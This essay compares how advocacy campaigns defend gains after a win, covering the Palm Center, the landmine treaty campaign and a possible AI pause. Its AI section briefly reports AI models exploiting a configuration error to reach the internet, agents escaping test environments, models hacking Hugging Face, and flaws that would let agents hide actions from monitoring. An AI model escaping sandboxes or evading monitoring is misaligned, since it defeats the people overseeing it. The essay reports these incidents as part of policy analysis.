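Aaron Belkin, a political scientist, founded what became the Palm Center at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 1998. At the time, the military followed "don't ask, don't tell", under which gay people could serve only if they kept their sexuality secret. The center's researchers found and publicized cases in which the military had dismissed Arabic linguists for being gay when it was short of interpreters. In 2008 the center persuaded more than 100 retired generals and admirals to sign a statement against the policy, which Congress voted to repeal in 2010.

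From 2013 the center worked almost entirely on the separate ban on transgender troops. Belkin expected opponents to argue that transgender people were medically unfit, so the center set out to refute that argument first. According to the Palm Center's *Lifting the Transgender Ban* (2021), the Obama administration lifted the ban on 30 June 2016, the Trump administration reinstated it on 12 April 2019, and President Biden ended it again on 25 January 2021. In late July 2020, a little over three months before Trump lost re-election, the center had published a memo arguing that a president could reverse the ban in under 30 days, according to the National Center for Transgender Equality's *Military Could Reverse Transgender Ban in Under 30 Days*.

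The center closed on 30 September 2022, twenty months after Biden lifted the ban. In its closing statement, the center listed its achievements and announced a website with its lessons and more than a dozen unpublished policy memos, but gave no reason for closing (Palm Center, 2022). Kime (2022) reported in *Leading Advocacy Group for Gay Rights in the US Military Shutting Down* that the center was closing with Belkin's departure. Belkin told her that there was more work to do, and that "future administrations will reinstate or try to reinstate transgender bans".

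The closure was therefore not a planned wind-down. Belkin did not claim that the center had finished its task, and he correctly predicted the next reversal attempt. The center most likely closed because it was a small institute built around its founder and did not continue without him, though its finances may also have played a part. Belkin said that others would carry on, naming GLAAD, a media advocacy group; the Williams Institute, a research center at the University of California, Los Angeles; and "a range of fierce litigators".

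### The ban of 2025

Trump signed an order against transgender military service on 27 January 2025. In February, the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth adopted a policy of discharging people with a diagnosis or history of gender dysphoria, the distress that can come from a mismatch between a person's sex and gender identity. This policy was harsher than the first Trump ban, which let transgender troops who had already come out keep serving, as Justia Verdict's *The Transgender Military Ban* (2025) notes.

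GLAD Law and the National Center for Lesbian Rights sued the day after the order, and Lambda Legal and the Human Rights Campaign's foundation brought a second case in February. GLAD Law, the National Center for Lesbian Rights and Lambda Legal had all received some of Freedom to Marry's leftover money in 2016, though for marriage work. In March the federal judges in the two cases, Ana Reyes and Benjamin Settle, blocked the ban. Both accepted a Pentagon study of troops with gender dysphoria as valid, but concluded that officials had picked out two of its findings to make those troops look like a burden.

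On 6 May 2025 the Supreme Court let the ban take effect while the cases continued. The majority gave no reasons, and three justices dissented. Two days later the Pentagon began removing about 1,000 troops who had identified themselves as transgender. In December a divided appeals court in Washington, D.C., also let the government enforce the ban during the appeal in Reyes's case, and the ban was still in force at the end of 2025. Even if the troops win, many will have lost their careers by then.

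### A law and an order

Repealing the Affordable Care Act required a House vote and a Senate majority, so its defenders had seven months to persuade a few identifiable senators. Millions of people stood to lose insurance, and hospitals in Republican states stood to lose money. By contrast, Trump needed no vote to change the military policy, and the Pentagon counted only about 4,200 troops with a diagnosis of gender dysphoria, who had few ways to protest while in uniform. The 2020 memo had correctly argued that a willing president could change the policy almost at once, and this was true of both Biden in 2021 and Trump in 2025. Support inside the military did not prevent the change. Kime reports that about two-thirds of active-duty personnel in a Defense Department study published in 2020 supported transgender people serving.

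Unlike the lawyers, the Palm Center had researchers who worked only on this issue and good relations with senior officers. Probably neither would have stopped the ban. The lawyers had enough evidence to convince two judges, and the Supreme Court's order was not based on a gap in the research. The center's contacts in the Pentagon would have helped much less once the new leadership had decided on the ban.

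Belkin told Kime that inclusive policy needed to be "inoculated as much as possible" against a future president. The center closed four days after the interview appeared, with more than two years of a friendly administration left. It could have done more before 2025 and might have pressed for a law, though a bill on transgender troops would probably have done no better than the Equality Act, whose supporters could not find ten Republican senators in those years. Belkin himself proposed a Pentagon advisory board for LGBTQ personnel, modeled on a committee for women in the services that dated from 1951 and that Hegseth abolished in September 2025.

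## The landmine campaign: staying on after winning a treaty

Health Care for America Now and the Palm Center had closed by the time their opponents regained power. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines won a treaty in 1997 and stayed open to defend it. It has published a report on every country's record each year since 1999. In 2025, five governments decided to leave the treaty, and the campaign could not change their minds.

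### How the campaign won, and why it stayed

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close, so it can kill a farmer decades after a war ends. Six organizations, including Human Rights Watch, the Mines Advisory Group and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. They had seen what mines did to the communities where they worked and decided that only a complete ban would help. According to the campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), they quickly built a worldwide network through conferences and advocacy training.

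Lloyd Axworthy, then Canada's foreign minister, led the negotiations, known as the Ottawa Process. Governments that wanted a ban met outside the United Nations, because states that wanted to keep their mines could have blocked an agreement there. Egypt and Iran still object to the treaty because it was negotiated outside the UN. Delegates adopted the text in September 1997, and 122 countries signed it in Ottawa that December. The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize. Russia, China, India and the United States never joined the treaty.

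Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise never to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. When countries signed the treaty in December 1997, these were only promises. The treaty created no permanent inspectors, and each government reports on its own compliance. The campaign therefore turned to persuading the remaining countries to join and checking whether members complied.

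The American Anti-Slavery Society had split over whether a change in the law finished its work. The landmine campaign had an easier decision because its goal was a world without mines, and the treaty was a means to that goal. Some of its founding groups also cleared mines or treated the injured, work that would continue for decades.

### What it kept

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines describes itself as a network of organizations active in more than 100 countries. In January 2011 it merged its administration with the Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigns against a weapon that leaves similar unexploded remnants. Its *2011 Annual Report* (2012) describes one board of 17 organizations from 16 countries and a pool of shared staff, with each campaign keeping its own name and some separate staff. Adding a second weapon was a mild form of goal succession that let the two campaigns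 share the cost of one office.

Many national member groups also work on more than one weapon. Mines Action Canada has belonged to the campaign since 1994, according to its *MAC Biennial Report 2023 to 2025*. The group also helped found the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003 and a campaign against autonomous weapons in 2013. A group like this can survive years when landmines attract little attention, as Health Care for America Now's state partners survived between fights over health insurance.

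The campaign's central office has a small budget. Its US-registered body took in about $1.5 million in 2023 and spent about the same, according to Intellispect's *International Campaign To Ban Landmines Inc*, a summary of its tax filings. Its income had fallen by an average of 5.2 percent a year over nine years, which implies it started at around $2.4 million. These figures leave out what member groups spend. Freedom to Marry's charity spent more than four times as much as the landmine campaign's US body in 2015, the charity's last full year. Governments and other donors spent $1.07 billion in 2024 on clearing mines, helping victims and related work, roughly 700 times what the campaign's office spent in 2023.

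### How Landmine Monitor works

The campaign created Landmine Monitor in June 1998, nine months before the treaty took effect. The 2025 edition credits an editorial team of 12 people and more than a dozen researchers who cover over 30 countries. They work to a yearly cycle:

1. Researchers gather public information on each country. They use the reports that governments file under the treaty, official statements, press coverage, material that soldiers post online, and answers from officials and mine clearance workers. They sometimes make field visits but do not report from war zones.
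2. From January to October the editors update the country profiles and write chapters on government policy, on contamination and casualties, and on funding.
3. A committee of five member organizations reviews the text with the lead editors and senior staff.
4. The campaign publishes the report in late November or early December, close to the annual meeting of member states. In 2025 it did so on the meeting's opening day.
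5. Governments and others send corrections, and the editors revise their figures.

Revisions to casualty counts can be large. In June 2026 Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) counted 745 people killed or injured in Myanmar during 2025. By November the editors had raised the figure to 1,891, the highest of any country. Syria's figure stayed at 1,602, so the revision moved Myanmar from far behind Syria to ahead of it.

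The editors also match their claims to the evidence. In 2025 they cited soldiers' social media posts as "increasing indications" that Ukraine was using antipersonnel mines, but said the scale was unclear. A year later they concluded that Ukraine had produced and used new mines, including some that were 3D-printed and others dropped by drones. They were more cautious about Cambodia, which Thailand accused of laying mines along their shared border in July 2025. The 2025 edition reports the accusation, Cambodia's denial and a British expert's opinion that the mines had been in the ground for no more than a few months, but does not conclude that Cambodia broke the treaty. The 2026 edition still treated mine use there as unconfirmed, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

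Governments take the campaign seriously enough to give it evidence. Thailand asked the UN Secretary-General to seek an explanation from Cambodia, as the treaty allows, and sent the campaign a copy of a related submission to a treaty committee. Cambodia replied through the Secretary-General's office in October 2025.

Governments also fund the research, which raises a question about its independence. Nine governments and the Holy See funded the 2025 edition. The United States restricted its money to subjects other than ban policy, such as casualties and clearance. The editors still criticized the 2024 US decision to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, which seemed to reverse an export moratorium dating from 1992.

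The campaign calls Landmine Monitor the "de facto monitoring regime" for the treaty. That description is fair, but governments don't have to act on the Monitor's findings. Greece was supposed to destroy its stocks of mines by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010. Both still had mines in 2026, although the editors had identified them as violators in successive editions.

### Results before the withdrawals

The treaty had 166 members by mid-2025. Nearly three-quarters of them ratified or joined after it took effect in March 1999, by which time a campaign that closed after winning the treaty would have been gone. Ninety-four countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 32 have finished clearing their land, most recently Croatia in March 2026. Cambodia's prime minister told a treaty conference in 2024 that clearance had cut his country's casualties from more than 4,300 in 1996 to fewer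 than 100 a year, according to TRT World's *UN chief Guterres, Pope Francis call for end of anti-personnel land mines*.

Governments and mine clearance groups also deserve credit for these results, and the end of several wars helped. The campaign contributed most visibly by pressing governments that had signed the treaty but not ratified it, and members that were late with their duties. Progress had slowed well before 2025. No country joined between December 2017 and March 2025. In 2014, members set a goal of clearing their land by 2025, but only five finished in the eleven years that followed.

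### Why five governments left

All five countries that left border Russia. On 18 March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. They said regional security had "fundamentally deteriorated" and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in weapons to defend NATO's eastern flank. Finland's prime minister announced on 1 April that the country would prepare to leave too. He said Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be ready for changes in its security.

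Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022. Its neighbors therefore saw the treaty as restricting the defenders but not the likely attacker. Military analysts thought mines could help Ukraine slow Russian advances, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025).

Some of these countries' commanders had recently disagreed. Latvia's armed forces reviewed whether to leave the treaty in January 2024 and advised against it. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that more modern weapons did the job better, that mines were ineffective against mechanized infantry, and that guarding minefields around the clock would take many soldiers. In December 2024 Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that his forces could defend the country without withdrawing.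 Finland's military had said in 2022 that it did not see antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. These opinions weaken the case for leaving but don't settle it. Merilo said only that there was "currently" no need, and governments may want mines to deter an attack that their armies do not yet expect.

A member leaving the Mine Ban Treaty must notify the UN and wait six months. If it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes these as the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

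### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could not use the same route because it was already at war. It told the UN on 18 July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty until the war with Russia ended. Its lawmakers cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state suspend some treaties after a "fundamental change of circumstances". They argued that Ukraine had signed the mine ban counting on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

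The campaign answers that the ban applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations, and was written with war in mind. It also argues that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out the change-of-circumstances argument during armed conflict. That argument is weaker than the campaign suggests, because Article 73 only leaves open how a war affects treaties. The ban's own wording is the better argument, since a rule against a weapon of war would mean little if an invasion could suspend it.

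### The campaign's response

The campaign had staff, members and contacts in place, so it could respond within weeks. Its members attended the treaty's June 2025 meeting in Geneva, where one lobbied Poland's delegate, and they hung a banner outside the UN office calling on the five countries to stay in the treaty. The campaign gave the treaty's president and the five governments a petition with more than 80,000 signatures from across Europe. It also presented an appeal from 21 prominent people, including Axworthy, and published a statement by 101 Nobel laureates. In October it urged the five countries to reverse course and not to make or use mines.

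The campaign was less successful at getting other governments to object. The UN Secretary-General, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the African Group of states all expressed concern, but the 2025 report found only 22 individual member states that had done so, about one in seven of those still in the treaty. It called the public reaction "relatively muted". Many of the quieter governments may have sympathized with Russia's neighbors or wanted to avoid a quarrel with allies.

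None of the five countries changed its mind. The campaign could present evidence of harm to civilians and point to other countries' disapproval, but ministers in the five countries were thinking about an invasion. The campaign also had few organized allies at home like those that protected the lasting reforms Patashnik studied, since neither Finland nor Poland has many recent mine victims and most of the people the treaty protects live elsewhere.

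Lebanon fits this explanation. Since the early 2000s, its government had cited security as its reason for staying out of the treaty, but it joined on 1 May 2026 in the middle of a conflict, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). UN peacekeepers estimated in 2023 that mines and cluster munitions affected at least 200,000 people there. Ukraine does not fit, since it is among the most heavily mined countries and still uses mines. The needs of an army under attack seem to have outweighed the harm to civilians who will live with the mines afterward.

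### The position in late 2026

According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), the treaty had 162 members in November 2026, still including Ukraine. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Much of the increase came from Syria, where refugees were returning to contaminated land. Poland was preparing to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and its officials had said it might export some to allies. Finland planned to start producing one million in 2028.

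Those plans also show one lasting benefit of the treaty. Finland was free to make mines from January 2026 but does not expect to begin for about two years. Poland's factories might start at the end of 2026, ten months after the country left the treaty. If both countries had kept their old stockpiles, they would have had mines ready on the day they withdrew. Pressing governments to destroy those stockpiles was one of the campaign's main jobs after 1997.

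The withdrawals came more than 26 years after the treaty took effect, long past the ten years in which American laws are most at risk. A caretaker office with money for a decade would have closed around 2009, long before they began. The landmine campaign can still publicize each new factory and each new use of mines, but its income has been shrinking, and mine action depends on a few governments for funding. Five donors provided 62 percent of international funding for mine action in 2025, when the United States froze its foreign assistance.

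## What an AI pause campaign should keep after a win

The landmine campaign stayed open after 1997 because its treaty created no inspectors and many countries had yet to join. An AI pause campaign that won would probably also have to watch for cheating and for governments that wanted to leave. The paused companies would have far more to gain from restarting than anyone had from making landmines. Nobody has won such a pause, so any advice about the aftermath is inferred from older campaigns and from what AI companies and governments did in 2026.

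### What the campaigns ask for

PauseAI, a protest movement that a software entrepreneur founded in the Netherlands in 2023, makes the broadest demand. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, it asks for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI development, "ultimately anchored in a binding international treaty". An older proposal said that countries and companies will not risk their competitive advantage with a long pause while others carry on (PauseAI, 2024). The German branch says the treaty must include the United States and China, according to the Protestant weekly Sonntagsblatt (*Kundgebung fordert Pause bei Entwicklung von KI*). The movement is small but widespread. Hundreds of people marched through London in November 2026 (Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*). The German group joined protests on 14 November that, by its count, took place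 in 17 cities in six countries (Berliner Zeitung's *Das könnte das Ende der Menschheit sein*).

ControlAI lobbies lawmakers to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Its *Campaign Statement* for Canada calls on the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" international regime.

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, organized a statement in October 2025 that also called for a ban on superintelligence. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI; Prince Harry; and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Under the statement, the ban would stay until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and there is "strong public buy-in".

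The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about superintelligence for many years, has drafted a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its fifteen articles. The first, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bars members from building superintelligence or letting anyone under their jurisdiction work toward it. Other articles limit training by the number of computing operations a developer uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the treaty as a halt until development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe.

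These demands would be met at different points. A ban on superintelligence alone could leave companies free to build every system short of it, which PauseAI would not accept. If Congress passed such a ban, the Future of Life Institute could claim to have achieved much of its goal while PauseAI had won very little. Each campaign would therefore do well to write down what counts as a win well before it gets one, when nobody's job depends on the answer.

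### Which events of 2026 could count as a win

| Kind of win | Closest thing in 2026 | How it ended, or could end |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell short | Anthropic dropped it in February |
| Company pledge | OpenAI's training pauses of August and September | OpenAI restarted within weeks each time |
| Company pledge | Anthropic's delay in training its next model | Due to end in January 2027 unless Anthropic extends it |
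| Company pledge to the government | The White House accord of September | Any signatory can stop complying, because the accord is voluntary |
| Executive order | None that imposes a pause | A president can revoke an order with one signature |
| Statute | A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, still in committee | Regulators meet its conditions, or a later Congress repeals it |
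| Court order | A lawsuit against five companies | A higher court suspends or reverses the order |
| Treaty | Drafts | A member withdraws or cheats |

Company pledges have proved the weakest kind of win. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February that it had dropped the promise and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Such a policy gives the least protection in a close race, when companies are most likely to cut corners.

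In July an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for preparations for a possible slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the debate that followed in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Preparing for a slowdown is useful, but it is not a pause, so a campaign could not count signatures on that letter as a win.

The companies went further in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out that the companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. Competition, profit and Trump's opposition stood in the way of doing it together.

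OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get onto the internet, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

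OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A campaign that had declared victory and closed at the end of September would have been winding down as training restarted, and its supporters would have learned of the restart three weeks later.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would move pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security work fell behind. Smaller-scale research continued in the meantime, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later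 models more capable. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

A pause campaign would be unwise to count this as a win. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to slow down enough to build powerful AI safely, while the campaigns want companies to stop until the public and scientists agree that it is safe. In his review, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls even the standards Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate".

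The White House accord belongs with the company pledges, even though Trump signed it alongside the heads of leading AI companies in September. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, but not a halt to training. The companies promised to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

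An executive order would bind the companies more firmly, but Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. A later president could order a pause, but the next one could lift it, just as presidents have reversed each other's rules on transgender troops.

A statute would be the first result a campaign could fairly call a national win. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) describes the bills that Sanders and Casar introduced in September. The House version would bar companies from training, modifying or newly releasing AI systems above 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. It would also ban superintelligence outright, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some reckless breaches. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November,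 and Sanders intends to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber.

The bill's terms suggest how such a pause might end without a repeal. A president who disliked the pause could quickly fill the department with friendly officials, who would write weak rules. The department's head, who would adjust the computing threshold every year, could also raise it until few systems fell under it. Both moves would be lawful and would get less news coverage than a vote in Congress. A federal law might also cancel stricter state laws. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had promoted raised that possibility in October, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the draft. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo,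 2026) reports that lawmakers in Britain are also seeking a ban on superintelligence.

In November four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI from developing and releasing new models, arguing that the companies were causing a public nuisance (Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*). If the groups won an order, a higher court could suspend it during the appeal, so that would be a poor time for a pause campaign to close.

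PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI all ask for an international agreement, so by their own standard only a treaty would complete their campaigns. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked governments to agree on a framework for AI risks within a year, but that framework might not include a pause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice. If negotiators copied that clause into an AI treaty, companies could resume training about three months after their government gave notice.

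Signing a treaty may not start a pause. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* proposes a treaty under which countries would pause only when AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, judged the risks unacceptable. A campaign that won this treaty would still have to make sure the institutes had the access and independence to make that judgment.

### How a pause differs from a marriage ruling

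Unlike supporters of same-sex marriage, who never wanted the Obergefell ruling to expire, most supporters of an AI pause want it to end one day. Their conditions for ending it vary widely. The Sanders and Casar bill could release companies within a year or two if officials worked quickly, while the Future of Life Institute's test of scientific consensus and public support might take decades to meet. PauseAI's German branch asks for broad agreement that safety and democratic control are in place. Because it is still unclear which conditions should have to be met before limits are relaxed, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveys existing agreements and lists possible conditions.

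It is easier to argue for ending an AI pause than for overturning Obergefell, because opponents of same-sex marriage must argue for taking a right away from people who already have it. Opponents of a pause need only claim that AI has become safe enough, and they can do so while praising the pause and everyone who fought for it.

Breaches would also be harder to see. When a county clerk refuses a marriage license, the couple knows the same day and can sue. A forbidden training run would take place inside a company's or government's own data centers. Even the companies do not always know what their systems are doing. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and the company noticed only after the models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI software, during a test.

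Outside experts have struggled as well. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they reported in October. These reviewers had OpenAI's cooperation, which a company breaking a pause would not offer.

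The incentive to resume would last as long as the pause. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), notes that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. The company went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. OpenAI said that even its short September pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Clerks who resisted same-sex marriage had no such money at stake. Governments would also have reason to cheat, since each would fear that a rival was cheating.

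A pause would also have few defenders who would personally lose something if it ended, and it closely fits Patashnik and Weaver's description of the policies most at risk. If it worked, the public would see nothing happen, and some people would probably conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. Donors might drift away, as they did from gay rights groups after 2015. This is a guess about public opinion, but it follows a familiar pattern.

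### What a lapse would cost

Suppose a pause breaks down and companies resume work until somebody restores it. A common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably on their own, counted in the time a person would need. Anthropic says this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with the seven months researchers had measured by March 2025, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. If that pace returned when work resumed, the length would be multiplied by 2^(*t*/4) after *t* months. Models could then complete tasks about 2.8 times as long after a six-month lapse, and 8 times as long after a year.

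| Length of lapse | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | A comparable response in an earlier campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.04 times | 1.02 times | The Anti-Corn Law League's revival in 1852 |
| Six weeks | 1.27 times | 1.15 times | Health Care for America Now's return after the 2016 election |
| Six months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | Slightly longer than Congress took to protect same-sex marriage after Dobbs |
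| One year | 8 times | 3.3 times | |

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, could reliably complete tasks that take people about 12 hours. Starting from there, a six-month lapse would raise the figure to about 34 hours, and a year's lapse would raise it to 96 hours, or twelve working days. The 12-hour starting point only illustrates the multiples, since newer models already start higher.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

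- Progress restarts at once and at its old speed. Companies need time to train a new model, so the first weeks of a lapse might add very little.
- Nothing improved during the pause. If researchers kept finding better methods on a small scale, or companies kept buying chips, the restart would bring a jump and the table would understate the gain.
- The four-month doubling continues. Anthropic itself warns that unknown bottlenecks could slow it.
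- Longer tasks mean greater ability, but an eightfold increase does not mean eight times the danger. The danger might barely change, or one added ability might matter more than all the others.

Despite these doubts, the table is a reason to prepare the response in advance. A campaign that needs six months to find staff, money and a sponsor for a bill would lose much more than one that can act within weeks. A lapse would also be hard to repair. Restoring the right to marry puts couples back in roughly their former legal position, though some will have suffered in the meantime. Restoring a pause can forbid further training, but the models that companies trained during the lapse will still exist, and so will the knowledge of how to make them.

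### Eight things worth keeping

The division of work in the following table is a judgment based on the earlier cases. It goes beyond their evidence, because none of those campaigns had to defend a temporary gain against the richest companies in the world.

| What to keep | Where to put it |
|---|---|
| Compliance monitoring | A standing body |
| Technical staff | The same standing body |
| Contacts with legislators | The same standing body, or a permanent ally that already lobbies on AI |
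| Legal capacity | Hand over to permanent legal groups, with money attached |
| Supporter list | Hand over to the standing body or an ally, with each supporter's consent |
| Reserve fund | Hand over to a foundation or charity that will still exist in ten years |
| Recall clause | No staff, only named people who agree to serve |
| Public test for lifting the pause | Write into the law or treaty, with an independent panel to apply it |

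Monitoring is the strongest reason to keep a permanent organization, because breaches would be hidden and could come at any time. Government inspectors should do most of it. MIRI's draft relies on tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them, which no charity could do. An outside group can check whether the inspectors are doing their job, much as Landmine Monitor checks what governments report about their own mines. It could follow chip sales, power supplies to data centers, company filings and research papers, and take evidence from insiders. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of gambling with people's lives. People like him need somebody to call who will understand what they are describing and know how to protect them.

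An AI pause campaign needs technical staff after it wins. In the version of the MIRI treaty published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it now, but warn that new methods of building AI could weaken it. A company might find a way to make a much better model without crossing the computing limit. A lawyer reading the treaty would see no breach, and only someone who understood the method could explain why the limit no longer worked. The Anti-Corn Law League could call back its old speakers after six years because their subject had not changed. Former AI researchers would be out of date after even two years away from the field, and others would by then be working for AI companies. Keeping a few researchers working continuously is therefore more useful than having a long list of former staff.

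Contacts with legislators also go stale. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. In Britain it counts over 110 lawmakers in its coalition. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an analysis that favors more funding for the group, credits it with leading two House of Lords debates and an amendment in the House of Commons in March 2026. These relationships depend on particular people having explained a difficult subject several times, so few organizations could take them over. US House members face election every two years, and congressional staff change jobs often. If ControlAI closed after a win, much of its work would have to start again within a few elections. An ally with broader work could continue the outreach if it hired some of the same people. The Future of Life Institute is one possibility, because it also works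 on other global threats and runs a national advertising campaign for AI regulation.

Legal work is easier to hand over. Permanent organizations brought the 2015 lawsuits over marriage licenses, and Public Citizen is already in court over AI. It is harder to find someone with the right to sue. Any couple whom a clerk turned away could go to court, but a company's secret training run harms nobody in a way a judge would easily recognize. The San Francisco lawsuit may show how far public nuisance law can fill that gap. A campaign could avoid the problem by asking legislators to include a right to sue in the pause law, but it would have to do so before it wins. After that, a grant to a legal group would be enough. Freedom to Marry gave such grants in single payments for broadly described work, while a pause campaign could spread the money over several years and name the law it wants defended.

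A supporter list costs little to store, and a campaign can get permission to pass it on by telling people when they sign up which organization would hold it after a closure. The list must also be large enough to matter. In 2022, the Human Rights Campaign got more than 20,000 people to contact senators within five days. PauseAI's largest recent marches drew hundreds, so in an emergency it would probably have to rely on the members of larger organizations. A caretaker body that wrote to supporters twice a year would at least learn which addresses still worked.

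The reserve fund looks the hardest to create. PauseAI wrote that its money would run out in October 2026. A comment on PauseAI UK's first-year review quotes it as having funds only until the middle of the year. The British group was still organizing a march in November, so it evidently found money or managed without it, but neither group seems able to save. A win could bring a short burst of donations, which would be the time to ask for a reserve. Freedom to Marry stopped raising money within about three months of its ruling. The landmine campaign's US body spends about $1.5 million a year, so a similar office would need about $15 million to last a decade. Alternatively, the campaign could collect signed promises from donors to pay only if the pause came under attack, as the League did from its subscribers in 1852. Donors would pay nothing at first, but some would have died, lost money or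 changed their minds by the time the campaign asked for the money.

A recall clause has to suit a threat that may arrive without a bill or a public announcement. The League could treat the arrival of a hostile government as its signal. Supporters of a pause would need several signals, for example:

- A government gives notice that it will leave the treaty.
- A legislature takes up a bill to end the pause before its conditions are met.
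- Regulators raise the computing threshold without publishing a safety case.
- Inspectors lose access to a data center, or two independent experts report a run above the limit.

The restart clause should name about five people with the authority to revive the campaign and specify how to replace any who die or take jobs in the AI industry. Health Care for America Now came back without such a clause, but its state partners had never closed. A campaign with only a few hundred active members could not count on having partners that stay open.

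The campaign should settle the test for ending a pause before the pause begins. OpenAI proposes something similar for superintelligence in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had dealt with the risks of one level before moving to the next, first by showing that people can monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI wants to measure progress by how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that companies calculate this differently. Amodei would let a qualified agency set the thresholds. A campaign's test would need to be as detailed. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean that a stated share of researchers in a survey agree that specific safety problems are solved, and "public buy-in" could mean a vote in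 each legislature. A panel with no financial ties to the companies or the campaigns could then announce whether the evidence met the test.

### The case for closing

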